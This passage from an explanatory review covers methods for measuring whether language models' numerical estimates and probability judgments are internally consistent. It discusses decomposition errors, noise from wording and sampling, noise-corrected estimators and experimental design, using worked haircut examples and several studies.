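They also use a second score that allows for noise. It is based on a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster would be slightly inconsistent by chance, so a set of answers fails only if it deviates by more than 2.58 standard deviations. The number 400 is assumed for every model, so a model whose replies vary more than this forecaster's would can fail even if its average answers are coherent.

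### Consistency checks for forecasters

The method grew out of *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), in which Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tried to find errors in systems whose answers nobody can verify yet, including forecasts of distant events. They put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and took the median of several replies. They scored each kind of inconsistency on its own scale from 0 to 1 and counted a score above 0.2 as a strong violation.

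When the models judged an event and its opposite, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations in 52.6% of pairs and GPT-4 in 10.9%. On Bayes' rule, which requires P(A if B) × P(B) to equal P(B if A) × P(A), the rates were 68.6% and 58.8%. Fluri and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was clearly more consistent except on this more complex check. Part of the contrast may come from how the two checks are scored. For an event and its opposite, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100%. The Bayes score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points counts as strong.

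To see how much of the inconsistency was due to chance, they repeated questions four times with the same wording. Chance accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found between different wordings.

The 2025 study replaced the separate scales with the trader's profit, which has the same unit for every check. It tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. The questions came from prediction websites and news articles, and all concerned events after the models' training data ended. For each of ten rules of probability, most models answered 500 sets of related questions, with each question in a separate query.

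At the 1-cent threshold, OpenAI's o1-mini was inconsistent on 58% of the pairs of opposite questions from prediction websites and 52% of those from news articles. It failed the test of the law of total probability, which corresponds to comparing a direct estimate with a weighted average, 47% and 45% of the time. These rates include noise and describe a model that is now two years old.

Paleka and colleagues then compared inconsistency with accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities. Forecasters that gave the trader a larger average profit tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for the product rule, but only 0.20 and −0.11 for the law of total probability, although the score that allows for noise raised these to 0.77 and 0.06. The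 comparison involved few forecasters, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlations don't show that removing an inconsistency makes a forecast better.

The study tested that by replacing GPT-4o mini's answers with the prices the trader would choose, such as the 55.5% in the example. After four rounds on pairs of opposites from the news questions, the failure rate for such pairs fell from 43% to 9%, but failures on the product rule rose from 88% to 96% and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. One round based on the law of total probability improved the Brier score to 0.172. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy across all the variants they tried.

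## When the decomposition itself is wrong

The haircut formula counts haircuts given at home, but the target question asked only about those given by hairdressers. If one haircut in five is given at home, this error accounts for −0.10 of the −0.30 gap. To correct this, the researcher can ask the model in a new conversation what share of all haircuts hairdressers give, and multiply the implied estimate by that share. With a share of 0.8, the implied estimate falls to 240 million. The remaining gap of −0.20 needs another explanation.

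Often nobody knows the missing factor exactly, so it helps to calculate how large an error in the formula would explain the whole gap. Here, hairdressers would have to give only half of all haircuts. If their share is between 0.7 and 0.9, a gap of −0.15 to −0.26 remains.

### Missing, overlapping and mismatched parts

Leaving a needed share out of a formula makes the implied estimate too high, because a share is below 1. If a researcher's formulas often omit one, the mean signed gap will be negative even for a perfectly coherent model, and its direct estimates will seem too low.

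A sum can be too high because its parts overlap or too low because they leave something out. Adding up haircuts in salons, barbershops and shopping centres counts haircuts at a shopping-centre salon twice. Adding only salons and barbershops leaves out haircuts by hairdressers who visit customers at home. The law of total probability also requires cases that don't overlap and that cover every possibility. If a faulty pump can have two of its three listed faults at once, or a fourth that nobody listed, the weighted average no longer gives the right probability.

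A weighted average can also use the wrong weights. Some of Potash's questions ask how likely an outcome would be if someone imposed a treatment. This can differ from how likely the outcome is among cases that happened to receive the treatment. One setting involves batteries from different production lines. Suppose two lines make equally many batteries, and customers fast-charge 80% of those from line A and 20% of those from line B. Among fast-charged batteries, 10% of those from line A and 30% of those from line B fail. Line A supplies 80% of the batteries that customers fast-charge, so 14% of all fast-charged batteries fail. If customers fast-charged every battery, each line would supply half, and 20% would fail.

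If a researcher asks about the batteries that customers actually fast-charge but gives each production line a weight of one half, even a perfectly coherent model will show a gap of −0.43 log-odds. That is larger in magnitude than the average absolute gap of Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent model in Potash's test. Potash instead asks what happens when fast-charging is imposed and uses the weights that match that question, a method known as back-door adjustment. This method is exact only if the production line is the only thing that influences both charging and failure, and if charging does not influence the line.

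Mismatched definitions are harder to spot because the formula looks right. Even the corrected haircut formula has a small mismatch, since hairdressers also serve tourists and some inhabitants have their hair cut abroad. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* gives the example of how far the ocean surface would rise if the ice caps melted, a question for which sources may define "ocean surface" differently.

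That study had GPT-3.5 sort 556 Fermi questions into 252 clear ones and 304 that were unclear or unusually specific. It scored answers from 0 to 1, with a tenfold error lowering the score by a third of a point. With the most detailed prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 0.500 on the clear questions and 0.353 on the others. The difference fits the idea that vague terms cause errors, but the unusually specific questions may have been harder. GPT-4 and Llama 3 also did better on the clear questions, though their scores on the two groups don't average out to the overall scores the study reports.

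A decomposition can also go wrong by applying one year's figure to a long period. One reference solution from Kalyan and colleagues estimates how many cigarettes people have ever smoked by multiplying 6.9 trillion cigarettes sold per year by the 157 years since cigarettes first went on sale, which gives about 1.08 quadrillion. But people smoked far fewer cigarettes in the early decades.

### Averages that may not be multiplied

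A share can be correct and still be the wrong one for the formula. Suppose that people fall into two equally large groups:

| | Haircuts per person | Share by hairdressers | Haircuts by hairdressers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Second half | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| Average person | 6 | 75% | 4.8 |

Multiplying the averages gives 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 haircuts by hairdressers per person, but the true mean is 4.8. For 50 million people, the estimate is 225 million haircuts instead of 240 million, a decomposition error of +0.03.

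The product is too low because people who have more haircuts also go to a hairdresser for a larger share of them. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how strongly the two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance is found by multiplying each group's deviations from the two averages and then averaging the results. The first half is below average by 2 haircuts and by 0.15 in hairdresser share, and the second half is above average by the same amounts. Both products are 0.3, so the covariance is 0.3, which is the amount missing from 4.5. If the two quantities were uncorrelated, the covariance would be zero and multiplying the averages would give the right answer.

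The right factor is hairdressers' share of all haircuts, which is 4.8 / 6 = 0.8. The 0.75 is the average of each person's individual share. The questions "What share of haircuts do hairdressers give?" and "What share of a person's haircuts do hairdressers give, on average?" sound almost the same but have different answers. A model that answers 0.8 to the first and 0.75 to the second is correct on both.

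The error can be much larger when a few people account for most of the total. If one in ten of a shop's customers orders 50 times a year and spends $100 each time, while the others order once and spend $10, the average customer spends $509 a year. Multiplying the mean number of orders (5.9) by the mean of the customers' order values ($19) gives $112, which is too low by a factor of 4.5. Someone estimating the size of a market could easily make this mistake.

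Medians have a different problem, because the medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the total. Suppose one person has six haircuts at home and none at a salon, a second has four at a salon, and a third has six at a salon. The median is zero for home haircuts and four for salon haircuts, which sum to four, but the median for all haircuts is six. Asking for medians throughout therefore does not guarantee that the sub-estimates will add up to the total, even if the model understands every question.

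### False of the world, or rejected by the model

Kalyan and colleagues also estimate how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment. Their reference solution multiplies 1,270,000 people airborne worldwide by Europe's 6.7% share of the Earth, which gives 85,090. This assumes that air traffic is spread evenly over the globe, including the poles and the open ocean. A model could give both figures and a direct estimate of 200,000 without being inconsistent, because it may have learned that the skies over Europe are busier than average.

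So violating a false formula does not by itself prove that a model is inconsistent, but it does if the model's own assumptions imply that formula. For example, a model that assumes nobody ever has a haircut at home must multiply population by haircuts per person, so its answers of 150 million and six contradict each other.

Even a true formula can show an inconsistency only if the model accepts it or it holds necessarily, as a law of probability does. Suppose hairdressers gave every haircut, but a model's answers wrongly implied that a fifth took place at home. A direct estimate of 240 million would be wrong but would still agree with the model's other answers. An example of a formula that holds necessarily is the number of hairdressers times the mean number of haircuts each one gives, which equals the total they give by the definition of a mean.

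Most Fermi solutions are deliberately approximate. Kalyan and colleagues, for example, treat Mount Everest as a cone and assume that all the ice on land is in Antarctica. These simplifications are reasonable for getting the right order of magnitude, but they make a twofold gap hard to interpret.

### Failures in the 2021 benchmark

Early models often failed to produce a sensible formula. Kalyan and colleagues trained Google's T5 language model to answer Fermi questions either directly or by writing a program that calculates the answer, and scored the results on the same scale from 0 to 1. Given the necessary facts, a version of T5 trained on both real and synthetic questions scored 0.36 with programs and 0.16 with direct answers. Given only the question, it scored 0.04 with programs and 0.21 with direct answers. Answering "1,000" to every question would have scored 0.22.

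About three quarters of the programs in the harder test ran without an error, but few made sense. One of the generated "facts" gave a city's population in square seconds. For the question about people over Europe, the program multiplied 10,000 people in the air by 10 "stations in Europe" to get 100,000. The calculation is meaningless, but the result scored 0.98 because it is close to the reference answer of 85,090.

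T5 used the right formula for the number of jelly beans in a bucket, dividing the volume of the bucket by the volume of a bean. But its estimate of the bucket's volume was over 130 times too small and its estimate of the bean's was about four times too large, so the answer was 10 instead of roughly 5,600. For a question about the history of smoking, both the formula and the values were wrong. The program included the same question about yearly smoking in the United States twice and multiplied 10 by 10.

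Small models newer than T5 still have trouble with the same benchmark. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* had a pool of open-weight models list their factors and leave the multiplication to a calculator. The average error of their combined estimates grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. The study concludes that the choice of factors was at fault.

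The calculator did not help, which suggests that arithmetic wasn't the main problem. But this result doesn't show whether the models used wrong formulas or put bad values into right ones. The order of the reply may also have contributed, because the models had to write their factors before the final number under the calculator prompt, but were told to give the number first under the ordinary prompt.

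### Exact identities

The cleanest way to rule out decomposition error is to use a formula that is always true. Potash uses the law of total probability in situations where the prompt defines all the cases. Some items start from 849 claims that combine several facts. Gemini 3.8 Flash split each claim into logically independent parts and replaced the real names with invented ones. Gemini then audited the splits, and Claude checked every claim that passed. A correctly split claim is true exactly when all its parts are, so the formula can fail only if both models missed a bad split.

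An exact formula doesn't remove wording noise or guarantee that the model interprets every question the same way. Some of Potash's prompts give only verbal descriptions, such as "most sources are careful". A model may take "most" to mean 60% in one conversation and 80% in another. The answers are then inconsistent even though the formula is right.

Everyday quantities also offer fewer useful identities. One is that the total number of haircuts hairdressers give equals the number of hairdressers times the mean number of haircuts each gives. But a model asked about "a hairdresser" may describe a typical full-time worker instead of the mean over all hairdressers, including those who work one day a week.

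### Formulas checked by people

Where no mathematical identity is available, people can check the formula. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) used questions that human annotators had split into two steps. Twelve models (4 billion to 671 billion parameters) answered each question directly and then in steps, with the first answer inserted into the second question. Models whose two answers agreed more often tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 on four collections of factual questions.

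One of their examples shows how a sensible decomposition can still go wrong. "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" becomes three questions: when the war ended, who was president then, and who his wife was. If a model answers the first with just "1945", the second has two correct answers, because Franklin Roosevelt died that April and Harry Truman succeeded him. The model can then name the wrong First Lady without making a factual error at any step.

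Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, took more care with the formulas and compared three ways of executing them. They started with 1,488 questions from six collections. A language model wrote the decompositions or converted existing ones to a common format, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They removed 55 questions for problems such as ambiguous wording, answers that depended on the current date, and faulty decompositions.

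Nine models answered the remaining 1,433 questions. In the direct version, the model saw only the question. In the "assistive" version, it received all the sub-questions and answered them in one reply. In the "incremental" version, it answered each sub-question in a separate call, which included the earlier answers it needed but not the original question. The table shows simple averages over the six collections for four of the models. Agreement means that the final answer matched the direct answer, whether or not it was correct.

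| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, assistive | Accuracy, incremental | Agreement, assistive | Agreement, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 27% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 52% | 52% | 42% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 71% | 67% | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73% | 73% | 69% | 81% | 78% |

Decomposition made Llama much more accurate, but it hardly helped Gemini and GPT-5.1, the strongest models in the study, and the incremental version lowered their accuracy by three to four points. Even these two, which newer models have since replaced, contradicted their direct answers about a fifth of the time. Faulty formulas can explain very little of this, since people had checked them all. On the hardest collection, GPT-5.1 used the same formulas in both versions but was right 54% of the time in the assistive version and 46% in the incremental one.

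In one case, GPT-5.1 answered "2002" when asked directly when work began on the world's second-longest road tunnel. Asked in steps, it named the Yamate Tunnel in Tokyo and dated the start of work to 1992, which matched the answer key. Such corrections were not typical. When the direct and assistive answers of GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed, both were wrong in about 67% of cases. For GPT-5.1, only the assistive answer was right in 15% of these disagreements, and only the direct answer in 18%.

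Disagreement was still a useful warning sign. On one collection, it flagged 90% of Llama's wrong direct answers, while asking the model if it was sure caught only 37%.

The comparison does not isolate the method of execution, because the assistive prompt included worked examples and the direct one did not. Each method also ran only once per question, so the agreement rates include noise from wording. Even when the formula has been checked, the question can still be ambiguous. One question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The answer is Germany if the founders are the six countries that began European integration in the 1950s, and Denmark if they are the twelve that formed the Union in 1993. A model that uses one meaning when asked directly and the other in the sub-question will give conflicting answers, even if it gets every fact right.

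Most of the questions in these two studies ask for facts such as names, places and dates, so their agreement rates are weak evidence about estimates, which can be close without matching exactly. Madhwal and colleagues did allow numbers to differ by 5% or by 0.5, whichever was larger. By that rule, 4.5 and 4.8 haircuts per person would agree, but the corresponding national totals of 225 million and 240 million would not.

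### Putting in the true values

A researcher with good statistics can test a formula without querying the model. Suppose people really have five haircuts a year and hairdressers give 200 million in total. The original formula then yields 250 million, so its decomposition error is log10(200/250), or −0.10.

This works only where the truth is known, and a bad formula can pass by luck, as T5's calculation for Europe shows. A formula can also be right for the true values but wrong for the model's. If frequent and infrequent customers really went to hairdressers for the same share of their haircuts, multiplying the averages would give the right total. It would still be the wrong formula for a model that estimates a larger share for frequent customers.

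The supposedly true values can also be wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* audited the benchmark's answer key by looking for questions on which 15 models broadly agreed but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. This flagged 29 of 529 questions. The researchers could independently check the answers to four of them, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

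### Asking the model about the formula

The researcher can ask the model whether it accepts a formula. An open question, such as which haircuts the calculation wrongly includes or leaves out, is better than "Is this formula correct?", because a model may agree with any formula in the prompt. If the model mentions haircuts at home, the researcher can ask what share of haircuts they make up and correct the formula. However, the model's replies may change with the wording of the question, just as its other answers may. A model can also reject a formula because of an exception that makes no practical difference, such as haircuts for tourists, so the researcher has to ask how large each exception is.

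Another option is to let the model write the formula. Bottman and colleagues did this with five reasoning models, taking the steps from each model's chain of thought. In all 16 comparisons, a standard confidence measure separated right answers from wrong ones better when combined with agreement between the direct and stepwise answers, and 12 of these differences were statistically clear.

A model's own formulas are sometimes wrong. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B decompose 120 of their questions and judged 103 (86%) of the results valid. A wrong formula can still reveal an inconsistency if the model accepts it. But a model may produce a formula in one reply and reject it in another conversation, so the researcher should check whether the model accepts it.

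### Using several decompositions

A second decomposition can help check the first if it does not share the suspected error. Suppose the model also estimates that the country has 100,000 hairdressers, who each give an average of 2,400 haircuts a year. This implies 240 million haircuts, excluding those at home, which supports the corrected formula and makes the direct estimate of 150 million look low. Splitting the population into men and women would not provide this check, because both groups' totals would still include haircuts at home. The implied estimate would probably be near 300 million again.

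A direct estimate of 150 million is unremarkable when different ways of calculating the quantity give anything from 100 million to 600 million. If the results all fall between 220 and 300 million, the formula is less likely to explain the disagreement. Even then, the same model supplies all the numbers and may make the same mistake in every calculation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* gave five models different instructions for the same question, such as multiplying factors, comparing the target with a familiar quantity, or narrowing it down between two bounds. This reduced the error of their combined estimate by only 4.6% compared with giving them all the same instructions, and the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tried.

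## How wording and random variation create apparent inconsistency

After the correction for haircuts at home, a gap of −0.20 remains between the two haircut estimates. Each answer comes from a single reply, and asking again might produce a different number, so chance alone can create a gap of this size even if the model's usual answers agree.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a model's answers centre on 240 million haircuts in total, six per person and a hairdressers' share of 0.8. These central values are coherent, since 50 million people × 6 × 0.8 is 240 million, but individual replies vary around them. If the direct estimate has a standard deviation of 0.12 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the replies fall between 182 and 316 million. The two sub-estimates vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.07 each, so about two thirds of the replies for haircuts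 per person fall between 5.1 and 7.0.

If the three answers vary independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. The standard deviation of the gap is therefore

√(0.12² + 0.07² + 0.07²) = 0.156.

With normally distributed noise, the mean absolute gap is about 0.8 times this, or 0.12. So even if a model had no persistent incoherence, its direct and implied estimates would typically differ by a factor of 1.3.

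The gap of −0.20 is 1.3 standard deviations from zero. A coherent model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five, so a single round of questions is weak evidence. If the researcher asks every question in nine wordings and averages the nine gaps, the standard deviation falls by a factor of three (the square root of nine) to 0.052. An average gap of −0.20 would then be 3.9 standard deviations from zero, and a coherent model would produce one at least that large in only about one test in 10,000.

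Each extra factor in a product adds its own noise. If each factor is as noisy as before, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.20 with five factors instead of two, and 0.25 with ten. With ten factors, a coherent model's mean absolute gap is 0.20, as large as the one in the haircut example. A researcher can therefore make any model look less coherent by breaking a question into more factors.

Sums behave differently because errors in the parts partly cancel. If a total is made up of ten equally large groups and each group's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.07, the standard deviation of the total is only about 0.02. In a weighted average, the effect of noise depends on the weights. In the textile plant example, adding 10 percentage points to the probability of closure if the Gazette is careless raises the implied estimate by 7.4 points. The same change to the probability of closure if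 the Gazette is careful raises it by only 2.6 points, because that case is less likely.

The answers may not vary independently, since the same wording can push several of them in the same direction. If one wording raises all three haircut answers by 0.05, the direct estimate rises by 0.05, but the implied estimate rises by 0.10 because it contains two sub-estimates, so the gap falls by 0.05. With only one sub-estimate, the gap would not change.

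### Repeating, rephrasing and changing the question

Some of the noise appears even when the prompt stays the same. A model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may answer 150 million in one conversation and 260 million in the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, but its replies can still vary slightly because of how the computation runs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) repeated identically worded benchmark questions at temperature 0 and found that correctness differed between runs in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Potash points out that most reasoning models do not let users set the temperature.

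Rephrasing a question adds another source of noise. "How many haircuts do hairdressers give in a year?" and "What is the yearly number of haircuts that hairdressers give?" ask for the same quantity, but a model may tend to give a higher answer to one of them. Repeating only one version would not reveal this. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, likewise notes that repeated queries average out the random choice of tokens, but measuring the effect of phrasing requires several prompts.

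*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compared the two approaches by giving models five attempts at each question. Using five wordings instead of one raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the share with five correct answers by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both differences were statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The scores measure only whether an answer was right, not how far a numerical estimate would move.

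Rewording a question can also change its meaning. "How many customers do hairdressers serve in a year?" includes people who only have their hair coloured, and "customers" could mean visits or individual people. A model that gives a different number for this wording is responding correctly, and treating the difference as noise would make the model look less stable than it is. Averaging the answer with the others would also shift the direct estimate towards a different quantity.

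*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all variants of a prompt to measure the same thing, with the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. An estimation test would also have to keep the unit, period and background information the same.

Changes of tone or persona are harder to classify. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which studies models' answers to questions about culture, combines three tones with ten wordings of a persona in its prompts. A change of tone is unlikely to alter what the haircut question means, but a persona might, since a model told to answer as a salon owner could reasonably leave out barbershops.

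### Biases that all the wordings share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between wordings. Suppose that all nine versions of the question about haircuts per person lead the model to give a figure for adults, although the population includes small children, who have fewer haircuts. Every answer is then too high, and so is the average. Adding more wordings of the same kind would not correct this, but adding one that mentions children might.

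This matters most when the wordings are minor edits of the same sentence. In the calculation above, averaging nine gaps reduced the standard deviation from 0.156 to 0.052 because each gap had its own noise. If the nine wordings share half of the variance, averaging shrinks only the other half, and the standard deviation falls only to 0.116. The average gap of −0.20 is then 1.7 standard deviations from zero instead of 3.9. The researcher would not see this problem in the scatter of the nine gaps, because the shared noise shifts them all together.

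Settings can have the same effect as a shared phrase. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* distinguishes random variation between questions, phrasings and repetitions, which shrinks with more data, from the effects of the temperature, model and scoring method. Those effects shrink only if the researcher varies these choices too. A gap that persists across nine wordings at one temperature and effort level may therefore disappear at other settings.

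### Subtracting the noise

Potash estimates the persistent part of the gap from three wordings, which begin "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each wording yields its own gap, measured in log-odds. The calculation has two steps:

noise variance = average over all questions of the variance of the three gaps

persistent size² = average over all questions of (mean of the three gaps)² − noise variance / 3

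The subtraction is necessary because averaging three gaps reduces the noise variance to a third but doesn't eliminate it. Squaring the average turns the remaining noise into a positive number even if the true gap is zero. Without the correction, a coherent but erratic model would appear to have a persistent gap.

For example, suppose the three wordings of one question give gaps of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0. The mean is 0.3 and the deviations from it are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the variance is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.09. Dividing by two instead of three corrects for having estimated the mean from the same three numbers. Subtracting a third of the variance (0.03) from the squared mean (0.09) leaves 0.06. The corrected size is the square root of this, about 0.24 instead of 0.3.

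Three wordings are far too few for a reliable estimate from one question. In the example, the estimated standard deviation of the noise is 0.3, but if the noise is normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true value runs from 0.16 to 1.9. The mean of 0.3 is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is not enough to show that this question has a persistent gap.

Potash's estimator therefore pools 83 comparisons from 57 items before subtracting the noise. It assumes that the noise has the same variance throughout, or at least that an average variance is good enough. The resulting intervals are still wide.

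The corrected result can even be negative. Gaps of 0.6, 0.0 and −0.3 have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.21, which gives 0.1² − 0.21/3 = −0.06. A squared size can't be negative, so Potash sets a negative pooled result to zero. This biases the estimate upwards for nearly coherent models, because chance can move their result above zero but not below it. A small positive value is therefore not evidence of incoherence. Potash instead checks whether a 95% interval, calculated by resampling the comparisons 2,000 times, excludes zero. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean absolute gap, but only Gemini's disagreement clearly persisted by this test.

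The square of the corrected size is the square of the mean true gap plus the variance of the true gaps across questions. The corrected size therefore still counts gaps of opposite sign that cancel in the mean signed gap.

Potash asked each wording only once, so the noise variance includes both the effect of phrasing and the random choice of tokens. This doesn't affect the correction, which has to remove both, but the study can't separate the two. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive models are to changes in prompts, has the same limitation and therefore treats its estimate of the variance due to prompts as an upper bound.

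### How much of the variation comes from phrasing

In *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) separately measured how phrasing and repetition affect numerical estimates. An expanded version of their study uses 24 questions on each of five topics, such as transport and personal finance. Each question has a blank with 12 possible entries. For example, one question is how many kilocalories an adult burns in an hour of a given activity, and the entries include walking, running and reading. Each question also has ten wordings, produced by translating it through two other languages and back into English. Five open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters answered every combination of entry and wording 25 times, giving 3,000 replies per question from each model.

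Averaged over the models, 38.5% of the variance in these replies came from the change of entry. This part is desirable, because running burns more energy than reading. Phrasing accounted for 15.7%, and the remaining 45.8% was variation among replies to the same prompt.

Averaging nine replies to the same wording divides the residual share by nine but leaves the phrasing share unchanged, so by these figures the remaining noise is 15.7 + 45.8/9 = 20.8% of the original variance. Averaging one reply to each of nine wordings divides both shares by nine, leaving (15.7 + 45.8)/9 = 6.8%. Nine wordings therefore leave about a third as much noise variance as nine repetitions, even though phrasing is the smaller source.

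The exact division between phrasing and residual variation is uncertain. In another check by Kunievsky and Evans, the shares were 26.6% and 34.2%, which would make using several wordings even more valuable. The models are old and fairly small. The analysis uses ordinary numbers instead of logarithms and drops replies more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the shares can't be converted into noise levels like the 0.12 and 0.07 in the haircut calculation.

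Individual questions differ greatly from the average. When asked how many hours a month a mid-sized city's social planning department spends coordinating events, one model gave answers that clustered around 40 for some wordings, between 60 and 80 for others, and often exceeded 100 for the rest. Wording accounted for 69% of the variance on this question. For a question about how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge in an hour, 93% of the variance in the smallest Llama model's answers was residual. Repeating one prompt would have reduced most of the noise in the bicycle estimates but very little of the noise in the event-hours estimates.

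Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduced the residual variation in all five models, especially the smaller ones. A researcher who tests one wording at a low temperature may therefore get nearly identical replies and conclude that there is little noise, even though another wording would give a different number.

Some of the variation attributed to phrasing may reflect changes in meaning. Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 reject paraphrases that did not match the original, then asked two people to check a sample of 200 pairs. The two judged that 95% and 91% of the paraphrases had kept the original meaning. Together they flagged 25 pairs, but both flagged only three. If people can't agree on which paraphrases change a question, researchers can't expect to remove them all. Extracting the numbers from the replies also added noise, because the annotators considered 6% and 9% of the extracted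 values wrong.

### Variation within and between framings

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, similarly separated the effects of wording from random variation, but for answers in words. They asked 29 models 20 questions, most of them factual, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice. Each question came in a neutral version and two versions with a cue that should not affect the answer, such as the user promising to fact-check it or to take it on trust. Each model answered every version 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted each model's 60 replies to a question into groups that contradicted one another, without seeing which version each reply came from.

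The study measures spread by entropy, which is zero when all replies fall into one group and grows as they divide among more groups. Total entropy is the average entropy within each framing plus the entropy due to differences between framings. If a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time under every framing, the total is 0.69, all from variation within framings. If it always answers "yes" under two of three framings and always "no" under the third, the total is 0.64, all from differences between framings.

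The 16 ordinary chat models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, each took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half did so on all 20. The other 13 models were versions of GPT-4.1 given extra training on narrow material, such as insecure code, and many of them contradicted themselves more often. When a model's answers varied appreciably, the spread within framings was several times the spread between framings.

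This is consistent with the finding in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* that replies to different wordings disagree more often than replies to the same wording. Replies to different wordings vary because of both the wording and the model's random choice of tokens, so the greater disagreement shows that wording has some effect, not that its effect is larger than that of random variation. Kunievsky and Evans likewise attributed a smaller share of the variation to wording than to the residual.

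Graham and colleagues' result is a reason to collect several replies to each prompt in numerical tests, because with only one reply per framing, random variation could look like an effect of the framing. The chat models' stability is weaker evidence about estimates, because most of the questions have a settled answer that a model can recall, whereas few sources report how many haircuts a country's hairdressers give. The framings also differ from ordinary paraphrases. One includes a paediatrician's belief that sugar makes children hyperactive, which an uncertain model could reasonably treat as evidence.

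Graham and colleagues also argue that a coherent model can have good reasons to vary its answers. One is ambiguity. The haircut question, for example, doesn't specify whether beard trims count. Another is indifference, when a model has to pick one option but has no preference. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o had to choose between options. When it was also given a neutral option, it chose that every time. Estimates can vary for a similar reason. A model that assigns about the same probability to every number between 100 and 300 million still has to give one, and it may give a different one each time. More precise wording can remove ambiguity, but it doesn't give the model the information it would need to narrow that range.

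A share of the variance can also mislead when the total is small. Graham and colleagues raise this objection to Hägele and colleagues' "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from variation. In a made-up multiple-choice example, a model that gives the right answer in eight of nine attempts scores 1, the maximum. A model that gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine attempts scores only 0.125, although it varies just as much. A coherence test should therefore report the noise in the same units as the gap, as well as its share of the total.

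### A design that separates the sources

A researcher can separate the effect of wording from random variation by asking each question in several wordings and collecting several replies to each. In the haircut example, the researcher could write nine wordings for each of the three questions (the total, haircuts per person and hairdressers' share) and collect five replies to each prompt, or 135 replies in all. Where possible, the same nine wordings should be used across all three questions, so that the researcher can calculate the gap separately for each wording. The wordings should differ substantially, and people should check that all nine versions of a question ask for the same quantity.

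The variance among the five replies to one prompt measures random variation. To measure the effect of phrasing, the researcher averages the five replies to each wording, calculates the variance of the nine averages, and subtracts a fifth of the random variance, which remains after averaging and would otherwise count as an effect of phrasing. Kunievsky and Evans instead use a statistical model that estimates all the components together. When they reduced the number of replies per prompt from 25 to five, the average shares changed by less than one percentage point, but they had far more questions to average over.

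If the goal is only to estimate the average gap, 45 wordings with one reply each would be more precise than nine wordings with five replies each. Repeating each wording helps separate random variation from the effect of wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* uses ten random repetitions of one standard prompt and, separately, 30 wordings at temperature 0. This takes 40 replies per question instead of the 300 needed to repeat every wording ten times, but it can't show whether some wordings produce more random variation than others. The study also leaves random variation undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid replies, because constant refusals could otherwise be mistaken for perfect stability.

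Researchers should ask the questions in random order over a short period, because a provider may update a model without changing its name. If the direct questions come before the update and the sub-questions after it, the change will look like incoherence. *The Dice Roll Method* warns that such drift is systematic but looks like noise in a single round of data.

The design also needs a control, a comparison in which the two answers should almost certainly agree. The researcher can tell the model that 50 million people each have six haircuts a year and that hairdressers give 80% of them, then ask how many haircuts hairdressers give a year, which should be 240 million. If the gaps in the control are as large as those in the real test, the likely causes are misread replies, confused units or faulty arithmetic.

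Potash included two controls of this kind. The first checked whether the probabilities a model gives to all the possible cases add up to 100%, and the median deviation was at most two percentage points for every model. The second used the questions about imposed treatments, for which the prompt supplied a table of counts. The mean absolute gap on these was almost zero (at most 0.002 log-odds) for five of the seven models. The larger gaps in the main test are therefore unlikely to come from the way Potash collected and combined the answers.

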